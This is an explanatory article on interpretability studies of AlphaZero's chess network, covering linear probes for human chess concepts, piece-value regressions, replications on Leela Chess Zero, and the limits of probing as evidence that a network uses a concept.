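# Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network and the attempt to teach its new ideas to grandmasters

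## AlphaZero, chess knowledge and what counts as a concept

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, introduced it in 2017. Earlier chess programs relied on rules of thumb that strong players had helped to write down, for instance that a queen is worth about nine pawns. AlphaZero had none of these rules. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and within four hours had overtaken Stockfish, the program that won the 2016 computer chess championship. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

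AlphaZero stores what it learned in a neural network, as unlabeled numbers. Researchers at DeepMind and Google have tried to interpret them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked in the network for ideas that chess players already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess apart from world champion. Both preprints were later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), in 2022 and 2025 respectively.

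### How AlphaZero learns and how it picks a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a network and a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, called the policy or the prior, and a number between -1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), called the value, which estimates how the game will end. It produces both before the program explores any continuation.

AlphaZero explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of them by running simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have a high prior, did well in earlier simulations, and have seldom been tried. The network then evaluates the position reached, and the search includes the result in the average for each move along the path. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it tried most often. The prior is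 therefore a first guess, and the search will choose a move with a low prior if the lines that begin with it keep leading to positions the network rates highly.

Training works by pulling the first guess towards the search's answer. In self-play the program runs 800 simulations for each move, for both sides. It stores each position together with π, the share of visits each move received, and with z, the result of the game (-1, 0 or 1). It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following quantity smaller, where v is the value and p the prior:

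l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the predicted value differs from the game's result. The second grows when the prior gives low probability to moves the search chose often, and the third penalizes large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training targets for the network. Training uses no human games, and the formula doesn't reward playing like a person.

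The claim that AlphaZero used "no human knowledge" needs a qualification. Silver and colleagues list what they supplied: the rules, an input and output shaped like the board, a cap on game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which they used to scale some random noise. The list does not include the relative values of the pieces, such as a rook being worth more than a bishop.

The network that McGrath and colleagues examined was trained for one million steps, compared with 700,000 in 2017. Each step updates the parameters once, using 4,096 of the most recent million positions. After every 1,000 steps, a newer copy of the network began generating the self-play games. To keep those games varied, the program added noise to the prior and chose the first thirty plies (moves by one side) at random, weighted by visit counts. The saved copies, called checkpoints, let researchers follow a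 network from random to superhuman play at about a thousand points.

The studies differ in whether they examine AlphaZero's network alone or together with its search. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the first study, used only the network, so the moves it analysed come from the prior and are not always the ones AlphaZero would play. Schut and colleagues used the search as well. They compare this combination of network and search with a simplified picture of how people play, in which a player takes in the important features of a position, thinks of a few candidate moves, and then calculates where each one leads. The network does something like the first two steps and the search does the third. The comparison is only rough, because AlphaZero searches about 80,000 positions a second, far more than a person can.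 But Silver and colleagues put Stockfish's figure at 70 million, and since AlphaZero wins while searching so many fewer positions, much of its strength must come from its network.

### Inside the network

The input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8, or 7,616 numbers. Twelve grids mark where each kind of piece stands, six for the player to move and six for the opponent, and two more record repetitions of the position. The network gets these fourteen grids for each of the last eight positions. The remaining seven hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. The program always turns the board to face the player to move, so the piece grids separate that player's pieces from the opponent's, not White's from Black's. The input doesn't include the value of a piece or the danger to a king, so if a later layer holds such information in a form that is easy to read off, the network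 has computed it.

After the input come about twenty blocks, one after another. Each puts out 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, its activations. A block copies the activations of the block before it, adds a correction, and sets anything negative to zero:

zₗ = ReLU(zₗ₋₁ + gₗ(zₗ₋₁))

Here zₗ stands for the activations of layer l, gₗ for the correction, and ReLU for the step that removes negative numbers. The copying lets a feature found early reach the end of the network almost unchanged. The correction comes from two rounds of filters that each cover a 3 × 3 patch of squares, so information spreads across the board gradually. A piece in one corner can affect the activations at the opposite corner only after about four blocks, and the network can't compute anything that depends on the whole board before then.

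The blocks feed into two output "heads". The policy head gives a probability to each of 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal ones set to zero, and the value head gives the single number v.

The two studies number the last layers differently. McGrath and colleagues count 20 layers before the heads, so their layer 20 is the last layer of the main body. Schut and colleagues count 19 blocks, then use 20 to 22 for the value head and 23 and 24 for the policy head, so their layer 20 is part of the value head. McGrath and colleagues apply the formula above only from layer 2 onwards, so their layer 1 is probably a plain filtering step, and their layer 20 is probably Schut and colleagues' layer 19.

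### Chess terms

The letters a to h name the board's files (columns) from White's left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name its ranks (rows) from White's side to Black's. Files a to d are the queenside and e to h the kingside, named for where the queen and king start. A move is written as a letter for the piece (K king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight, nothing for a pawn) and the square it goes to, so Qc1 means the queen moves to c1. An x marks a capture (Rxh5), a plus sign marks check, and O-O means kingside castling, in which the king and a rook move together to bring the king to safety. Three dots after the move number mark a move by Black, so 9...h6 is a pawn move on Black's ninth turn. Annotators add ! to a strong move, !! to a brilliant one and !? to an interesting one.

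Some ideas that every club player uses recur in the studies. McGrath and colleagues expressed these ideas as functions that turn a position into a number. They wrote some of the functions themselves and took many from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine that judges a position by a weighted sum of hand-written features.

| Term | What a player means by it | How the function measures it |
|---|---|---|
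| Material | The total worth of a side's pieces | Pawn 1, knight 3, bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9; in Stockfish 8 the values change with the phase of the game |
| Mobility | How freely the pieces can move | Depends on the number of squares they attack |
| King safety | How well the king can withstand an attack | Enemy pieces bearing on the squares around the king, the strength of its shelter, the pawns near it |
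| Space | How much safe ground a side controls | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, ranks 2 to 4 |
| Passed pawn | A pawn with no enemy pawn able to stop it from reaching the last rank, where it becomes a stronger piece | Yes or no; Stockfish 8 gives a bonus that rises as the pawn advances |
| Pin | A piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it | Yes or no, for pins against the king only |

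Other terms describe kinds of play. Tactical play aims at immediate gain, usually through a short run of captures and threats that leave the opponent little choice. Positional (or strategic) play aims at lasting advantages, such as better-placed pieces or a weakness in the enemy pawns. Prophylaxis stops the opponent's plan before it gets going. A single move can be several of these at once. None of the studies had a function for prophylaxis as such.

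### Elo ratings

Chess measures strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If the stronger player leads by d points, the standard formula gives an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 75 points, 10^(−75/400) is about 0.65, so E is 1/1.65, or about 0.61. Schut and colleagues drew their positions from disagreements between two versions of AlphaZero with this rating gap. A footnote in their preprint gives the expected score as 0.68, which would require a lead of about 130 points. The error doesn't affect their method, but it overstates the gap between the two versions.

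They are still right that 75 points is a lot at this level. DeepMind (2018) reported that in a later match of 1,000 games at long time controls, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Its average score was therefore 0.57, which is a lead of only about 52 points by the formula. Very strong players draw most of their games, which keeps the rating gaps between them small.

### Two meanings of "concept"

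McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a human-written function that takes a position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The functions in the table above are concepts in this sense. These functions don't depend on any network, so their values for a given position stay the same throughout AlphaZero's training. The first study tested whether these values can be recovered from the network's activations by using linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict them.

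A drawback of this definition is that it substitutes a function for the idea. Stockfish's king-safety score is a programmer's simplification of something a grandmaster judges by many more considerations. A network might represent king safety as a grandmaster understands it and still match Stockfish's score poorly.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" means it is useful for some task, and "unit" means it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. In practice, the researchers treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is a list of numbers, one for each activation and most of them zero. Multiplying each number by the matching activation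 for a position and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They find the direction in the network instead of starting from a named human concept. They accept it as a concept only if another player, human or machine, can learn it from examples and apply it to new ones.

The two meanings are related, because the weights of a successful probe also form a direction. In the first study, researchers start with a named idea and look for its direction, while in the second they start with a direction and have to work out what idea, if any, it represents. Both approaches assume that networks store ideas along straight lines in activation space. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but note that it has worked in many networks. They accept that they will miss anything stored in another way.

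### What people know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues explain their aim with a diagram of two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what machines know. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, while H−M is what only humans know and M−H is what only machines know. Their standard example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised Lee and the commentators. A candidate for H−M is the practical side of chess. People often choose a move because a tired or hurried opponent will find it hard to answer, whereas AlphaZero trained only against an opponent as strong as itself.

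This division is useful, though its boundaries are vague. No one can list everything in H, so the first study represents it with written functions and the second with a collection of human games. M−H is also broader than it sounds. Schut and colleagues separate three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set the first aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge, so a well-known idea counts as new if AlphaZero uses it where no person would think to. Computing power is harder to exclude in practice than in the definition, because AlphaZero finds its moves through search, and the shortest explanation of why a move is right may be the calculation itself.

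In the first study, McGrath and colleagues investigated how much AlphaZero's chess knowledge overlaps with human knowledge. Researchers had already found human ideas in other networks, but those networks had learned from photographs sorted into human categories or from text that people wrote, so the ideas could have come from the data. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so any human ideas in its network could not have come from its training data. McGrath and colleagues also had a practical motive. If nothing in the network matched anything a chess player could recognise, there would be little point in studying it further.

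Their preprint ends with the question of whether people could "learn something new" from such a network, which the second study addresses. For the answer to be yes, M−H must contain something and a person must be able to learn it. The first condition could hold without the second if AlphaZero's network contained ideas that even a world champion could not use.

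## Probing the network for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes for 209 human-coded concepts to each layer of copies of AlphaZero's network saved throughout training. If a probe predicts Stockfish 8's mobility score on positions not used to fit it, the probed layer contains information closely tied to mobility.

### The positions and the concepts

The researchers took 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. They computed the concepts and the activations for every position, removed duplicates, and sampled 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to tune them and 30,000 to test them. There was about one training position per game, so near-identical positions a move apart seldom ended up in both the training and the test set. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of yes and no positions. Some of these concepts are rare,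 so their training sets were smaller, with as few as 50,363 positions.

The researchers used human games because the mix of positions in AlphaZero's own games changes as it improves. On a fixed set of positions, a probe's score can only change because the network has changed. However, the probes describe how the network processes positions from human play, which may differ from the positions AlphaZero reaches in its own games.

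Stockfish 8's evaluation function supplied 93 of the concepts, which fall under thirteen headings. Five are the terms for material, mobility, king safety, space and passed pawns described earlier. Another five each assess one kind of piece other than the king, and the last three are imbalance, threats and the total score. "Imbalance" rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. "Threats" covers features such as undefended pieces and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable. Stockfish computes most of these for each side and for each phase of the game. McGrath and colleagues concentrated on the difference between the two sides, adjusted for the phase, because Stockfish uses that version to judge a position.

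They wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. Most of these are narrower, such as whether the player to move is in check, whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once (a fork), whether the player can capture the enemy queen, and how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file. One group records whether the human player in the game went on to capture on a particular square, so it doesn't fit the definition of a concept as a function of the position.

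### The probe and its score

For a concept with a numerical value, the probe is

g(z) = w · z + b

and for a yes-or-no concept it is

g(z) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at one layer, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as a probability. The researchers left the network alone and adjusted only w and b, to make this quantity as small as possible:

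(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

The first part is the average squared error over the N training positions, with cₙ the true value of the concept in position n. The second part is the L1 penalty, in which ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With 16,384 weights to adjust, a probe could easily fit coincidences in the training positions. The penalty grows with the size of each weight, so the fitting sets most of them to exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose it separately for each probe, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for numerical concepts and from 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no ones.

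They scored numerical concepts on the test positions by r², the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

An invented example with four positions shows how this works. The scores are in pawns, and their mean is 0.

| Position | Stockfish 8's score | Probe's prediction | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
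| A | −3 | −2 | 9 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 20 | 5 |

So r² is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. It would be 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that always predicted the mean. At 0.75, the typical error is half the typical spread of the scores, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the fraction of correct answers, minus 1. The answer is yes for half the positions, so guessing gets about 50% right and scores about 0. A probe that gets 90% right scores 0.8.

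### How to read a what-when-where plot

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer and training checkpoint. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface, with layer and training step on the horizontal axes and score as the height. They call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what concept becomes readable, when in training, and where in the network.

Two edges of the surface serve as controls. At layer 0, the probe works from the raw input, so a high score there means the concept was easy to read from the input alone. At training step 0, the probe works from an untrained network with random parameters, because even random filters turn the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new ones, some of which could make a concept easier to read by luck. If scores are low at both edges and high in the middle, training has produced the difference.

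As a third control, the researchers trained the probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. A probe flexible enough to fit anything would have fitted these too, but the scores were zero at every layer and training step.

### What became readable

Many of the surfaces have the same shape. The score stays low at all depths until around 32k training steps. After that, it starts low, climbs steeply over the early layers and levels off, typically past layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished the computation relevant to these concepts about halfway through its layers. They suggest that the later layers select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts, and that understanding those layers will take other methods.

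Stockfish 8's total score combines all its other terms into one evaluation of who stands better. Probes could predict almost none of it early in training, but their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. McGrath and colleagues call this level of accuracy surprising, but it is less surprising for the total score than it would be for a narrower concept such as king safety, because AlphaZero's network has to estimate who is winning to produce its value. Two competent evaluations of the same position will often agree even if they rely on different ideas, so the narrower concepts are better evidence that the network holds human ideas.

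Probes predicted several of those concepts well. They became able to detect whether the player is in check and whether the player can capture the enemy queen over the first few layers. A gradual rise is expected from the architecture, because the network can detect an attack by a neighbouring piece at once but needs several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of a diagonal.

Probes could detect mate threats from the network with high accuracy. A position contains a mate threat when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the player to move passed. The input doesn't record this, so working it out from the rules requires finding the opponent's checks and seeing whether the player has a legal reply to each. AlphaZero's search can do this kind of work during play, but the probes use the network without the search. Their accuracy kept rising through the whole depth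 of the network instead of levelling off halfway.

McGrath and colleagues concluded in their preprint that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. They connect this with the training method, which pulls the prior towards the moves that the search prefers, so predicting what the search will find improves the network's training score. The journal version says only that one-step planning is "arguably" encoded. This caution is justified because a probe can't distinguish calculating a mate from recognizing patterns that usually go with one, such as an enemy queen beside a king with no pawns in front of it. In either case, the network contains information about the opponent's next move before any search begins.

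### Concepts that fade and concepts that never appear

Three of Stockfish's terms, however, (threats, material and imbalance) are most readable at an early layer of well-trained networks and much less readable in the later ones. For imbalance, the drop in the later layers begins after about 100,000 training steps, when the network is already strong. So as AlphaZero improves, its later layers move away from Stockfish's version of these ideas.

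McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in later layers. The network may use the information for further computation and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. They take the drop as a sign that these concepts are intermediate steps that don't feed directly into the choice of move or the value. They also point out that looking only at a network's last layer, as researchers often do, would have missed concepts that are plainly present in earlier layers.

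The score for threats was fairly low even at its best. Stockfish's threat term both detects threats and assigns each a value, so a low score could mean that the network doesn't compute the threats, or that it computes them but weighs them differently. Since probes can accurately read the specific concepts of checks, queen captures and mate threats, the network probably detects threats but weighs them differently from Stockfish. The researchers add that the information may also be too spread out for their probes to read.

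Some concepts score low at every layer and training step. One is the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's only bishop, which matters to players because such pawns block the bishop. A few other concepts stay near zero throughout. A disproportionate number of these low-scoring concepts involve pawns. The researchers suspect this is due to their method, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe needs many weights to track them, and the penalty discourages that. Other concepts score high everywhere, including at the input, so their scores don't show what the network learned.

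### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

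The typical case is halfway through an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture. White is nine points behind at that moment, but the material will be level one move later. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the position as it stands, so it gives White a terrible result. This doesn't weaken Stockfish's play, because its search continues through a sequence of captures before it applies the function. A LessWrong post, *asot natural abstractions and alphazero*, gives the same explanation.

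AlphaZero's search has no such extension. Training fixes the number of simulations per move, and each simulation goes as deep as the tree reaches, so McGrath and colleagues are imprecise when they write that simulations run to a fixed depth. Their argument still holds, because a simulation can stop in the middle of an exchange, and the network then has to evaluate a position with a queen temporarily missing. If the network only counted pieces, the search would get a badly wrong evaluation. A network trained on the results of games will therefore tend to allow for the recapture. The researchers fitted the probe to imitate Stockfish, but the probe's errors lean towards what AlphaZero's network needs to compute.

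The L1 penalty alone does not seem to explain the outliers. It shrinks a probe's weights, which pulls its predictions towards the average and makes them too mild for any position with an extreme score. If that were the cause, the worst errors should be scattered among all kinds of lopsided positions. But when the researchers mapped the layer-10 activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, the outliers lay near one another, and many groups of positions with extreme scores contained none. They report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff. There are only twelve positions, but the pattern is specific and a mechanism explains it.

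### A second training run and an independent replication

AlphaZero's training starts from random parameters, and chance also affects the games it plays against itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained it again from a different random start and repeated the probing. The new plots closely resemble the old ones, both for Stockfish's terms and for the researchers' own concepts, so the common shape of the surfaces is not an accident of one run. But both runs used the same architecture, settings and concept functions, so their agreement can't show whether those functions measure human ideas well.

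Other researchers can't check the results on AlphaZero, because DeepMind has not released the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) used the closest substitute, a family of 20-block networks with almost the same design. These networks come from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains chess networks by self-play with AlphaZero's method. Hammersborg and Strümke fitted probes at every block of twelve saved versions, for eight yes-or-no concepts and one set of random labels.

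They report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero plots. The Leela networks first developed a strong representation of whether the player is in check, and soon afterwards of threats to either queen. Pawn concepts, such as two pawns of one colour on the same file, were represented more strongly in the earlier layers. The result therefore held for networks from a different organisation. But the study did not test any of Stockfish's numerical terms, so the evidence on the total score and on the late fading of threats, material and imbalance still comes only from AlphaZero.

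### From readable to represented

McGrath and colleagues want to conclude from these results that the network represents human concepts. A purely mathematical objection is that the board already determines the value of every concept that is a function of the position. By the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, no amount of processing can add information about the board. On this view, a concept cannot first appear at layer 10, because the information was already in the input at layer 0.

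The reply uses a different measure of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The coded text contains the enemy's plans as fully as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decoding adds no information in the classical sense and still makes it usable. To measure this, they fix a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use, and define the predictive V-information from X to Y as

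I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the smallest average loss such a reader can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H(Y | X) is the smallest with X. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals r² times the variance of Y.

The four positions in the table illustrate this. Without the activations, the best guess is the mean, and the average squared error is 20/4 = 5. With them, the error is 5/4 = 1.25, a reduction of 3.75, or 0.75 × 5. McGrath and colleagues can therefore interpret a rising surface as a measure of how much the network's computation has made a concept easier to predict from a weighted sum of activations.

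This answers the objection, with one gap. The theorem concerns the best linear predictor, but the probes are linear predictors fitted under a penalty, which can make them much less accurate. For example, with fixed piece values, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen, the difference in material is an exact weighted sum of the input grids, so a probe without a penalty would reach r² = 1 at layer 0. Yet according to the preprint, this concept becomes readable only after training, and more so in deeper layers, whereas each side's own material is readable everywhere.

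Rough arithmetic suggests why. The exact solution needs a weight for each kind of piece on each square, for both sides, and the absolute values of these weights add up to about 2,700. Even at the smallest λ, that makes the penalty about 8. If the players are typically within two pawns of each other, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of only about 4, so the fitting will produce a probe with almost all its weights at zero instead of the correct one. A side's own material varies much more, dropping from 39 towards zero over a long game, so the same kind of penalty matters less.

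In this study, "readable" means readable with few and small weights. McGrath and colleagues conclude much the same about material, that the later layers hold the difference in a compact form and the probe uses this instead of adding up pieces square by square. The reply from V-information can be repaired by allowing only small weights, as Xu and colleagues do when they estimate how many data points their measure needs. But probe scores for different concepts are then hard to compare, because the penalty on weights affects some concepts more than others.

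The penalty could also distort comparisons between layers, because a probe can use smaller weights where activations are larger, and the formula does not correct for this. This distortion is unlikely to be the main cause of the patterns, since it would affect all concepts at a layer in the same direction. The plots show scores for threats falling at layers where scores for other concepts stay steady.

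The penalty also makes the probe miss information that the network spreads over the board. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of 64 activations, one for each square, in which the activation for the enemy queen's square is positive whenever the player can capture her. Together, these activations would represent the concept perfectly. But queens get captured on some squares much more often than on others, so a penalised probe may keep weights only for the common squares. It would then miss captures on the rest, and r² would fall below 1.

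Linear probes, which compute weighted sums, can miss information even without this penalty. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the board from them. The rebuilt board was almost perfect, so the numbers must have contained facts such as whether White had a queen. Yet a linear probe on those numbers got worse at detecting the queen as training went on. A small neural network used as a probe did much better. AlphaZero's late layers may therefore still represent threats and material in a form that linear probes detect less well, and the pawn concepts that scored near zero may also be present.

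McGrath and colleagues avoided more powerful probes because a probe that is itself a capable network might compute the concept from the piece positions, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes control tasks as one remedy. Researchers also train the probe on a task whose answers the network would not be expected to encode, then subtract its score on that task from its score on the concept. The random-number control serves a similar purpose, and the linear probes passed it.

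Confounders are harder to deal with. A probe can succeed even if the network represents only something that correlates with the concept in human games. Testing on new positions shows that the correlation is stable, but it can't rule out a confounder, because the new positions come from the same archive and share its correlations. The random numbers don't help either, because they don't correlate with anything. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell a concept from its confounder. This matters most for broad concepts such as king safety, which overlaps with several other features of a position, and least for exact ones such as being in check, which few other features would predict as consistently.

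McGrath and colleagues call their choice of Stockfish 8 arbitrary, because other engines, and other versions of Stockfish, score positions differently. They chose this version because *Game Changer*, a 2019 book on AlphaZero's style by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, compares AlphaZero with it. Later researchers have kept it for the same reason. Because engines differ, a low score is ambiguous. When AlphaZero's late layers diverge from Stockfish on imbalance, the network may have lost a human idea, or it may have a better version of one.

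As the researchers say, no value of r² marks the point at which a network represents a concept. They treat a sharp jump from near zero to a high score, at a particular stage of training and a particular depth in the network, as better evidence than any single number. By this standard, which seems right, the evidence is strong for check, queen captures and mate threats, and weaker for Stockfish's composite terms.

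### From readable to used

The network may represent a concept without that concept influencing its moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, mentions information "left over" from earlier processing, which a probe can read even though no later step uses it. AlphaZero's design makes this plausible, since each block copies forward the previous block's activations.

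Pálsson and Björnsson tested the connection between probe accuracy and a concept's contribution to playing strength in Stockfish 15.1, which evaluates positions with a small neural network. They removed all positions containing a given concept from the training data, retrained the network, and had it play 9,000 games against the normal version. The drop in rating measured how much the concept contributed. Removing positions where only one side had a pair of bishops lowered the rating by 21.7 Elo points. For a pair of knights, the drop was 10.0 points. Yet probes detected these two concepts in the normal network with nearly identical accuracy.

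Across the six concepts Pálsson and Björnsson tested, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of rating was 0.69. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on an untrained network, which a what-when-where plot shows at training step 0, lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.64. Six concepts in one small network are not many, and removing positions may also remove other useful lessons, as Pálsson and Björnsson admit. But the result is enough to show that the height of a surface in such a plot should not be read as a measure of a concept's importance.

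Studies of other networks have also found that the information a probe can read is not always the information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could read little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier language-model experiments in which researchers deleted the information a probe had found, and the resulting loss in performance did not correspond to the probe's score. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a puzzle's solution can be readable in the middle of Leela Chess Zero's network and affect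 later computation, yet the final output can still favor a safer move.

McGrath and colleagues claim only that concepts correlate with activations. There is some indirect evidence that the network also uses the concepts. Training changes the network only to improve its predictions of the search's moves and the game's result, and after training a simple probe can detect mate threats from activations that previously held almost no information about them. It would be odd if this information had no use. Still, the network may use something related to the concept and represent the concept itself only as a by-product.

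Testing whether the network uses a concept to choose moves would require changing the concept and seeing whether the moves change. The researchers explain that this is difficult in chess because concepts can't always be changed independently. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, it can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check, so one can't switch off "the queen can be captured" and leave "in check" as it was. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output might then mean little. The researchers left such interventions to others and instead compared the concepts with the network's value estimate at each stage of training.

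## Which concepts shape AlphaZero's judgement as it trains

The probes predicted concepts from the network's activations. In a second experiment, McGrath and colleagues used the concepts to predict the network's value. Their formula is

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

where c lists the values of several concepts in a position, w holds one weight for each concept, b is a constant and v̂ is the predicted value. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. AlphaZero's value head ends with the same function. The researchers fitted w and b anew at each checkpoint, on 100,000 positions, to make the average absolute error as small as possible:

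(1/N) Σ |v̂ₙ − vₙ|

Here vₙ is the value the network gives to position n. The calculation doesn't use the network's activations, so the experiment can't show where in the network a concept is stored. But it can detect a concept stored in a form no linear probe can read, as long as the value rises and falls with it. A large weight means that positions with more of a concept tend to get a higher value when the other listed concepts stay the same. As with the probes, this is only a correlation.

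### Piece values

In the simplest version, c contains only five numbers: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. As a made-up example, suppose the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight or bishop, 1.0 for a rook and 1.8 for a queen, with b = 0.

| The player to move has | w · c | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| One extra pawn | 0.2 | 0.20 |
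| An extra rook, but one knight fewer | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.38 |
| One extra queen | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| Two extra queens | 3.6 | 1.00 |

A second extra queen barely changes the prediction, because one extra queen is already enough to win almost every game. Dividing all the weights by the pawn's weight gives 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9, the piece values in beginners' books. McGrath and colleagues did the same division at each checkpoint. This division removes any general growth in the network's confidence, which would raise all five weights together.

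They left out positions in which both sides had the same pieces, since the five differences are then all zero and the formula gives the same number for all of them. They also used absolute errors instead of squared ones, which limits the influence of positions where counting pieces is badly misleading, such as those halfway through an exchange of queens.

After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the piece values had settled near the textbook ones. The researchers repeated the fit for three training runs that began from different random parameters and got similar results.

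Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had earlier found similar piece values with a different method in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). They trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules. They too put piece-count differences through a weighted sum and tanh, but they fitted the weights to the results of games AlphaZero played against itself, not to its value estimates. For each set of rules, they used 10,000 games played at one second per move. The table below compares their values for ordinary chess and two variants with two sets of values that people use.

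| Source of the values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman (1999) | 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero's games, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero's games, Torpedo chess | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero's games, Pawn-sideways chess | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In Torpedo chess a pawn can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and in Pawn-sideways chess it can step sideways. More mobile pawns are worth more, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. This is good evidence that the familiar piece values follow from the rules of chess, since the same method gives quite different values when the rules change. People and AlphaZero could then have found those values independently.

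The decimals are less reliable. Tomašev and colleagues caution that their values are not a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less diverse than human games. The rook's 5.63 is slightly above the range of 4.5 to 5.5 they give for human systems. The rook's value lies between 4.76 and 5.37 in five variants that, by their account, don't greatly change how freely the pieces move, so an estimate of this kind could easily be off by several tenths of a pawn. The two studies also share four authors, including Tomašev, but one used game results and the other the network's judgement of positions, and neither result depended on the other.

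### From material to king safety

The second version of the regression replaces piece counts with six of Stockfish 8's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Stockfish computes these on different scales, so McGrath and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between positions. Each weight is then the change in the value (before tanh) associated with a change of one standard deviation in that concept.

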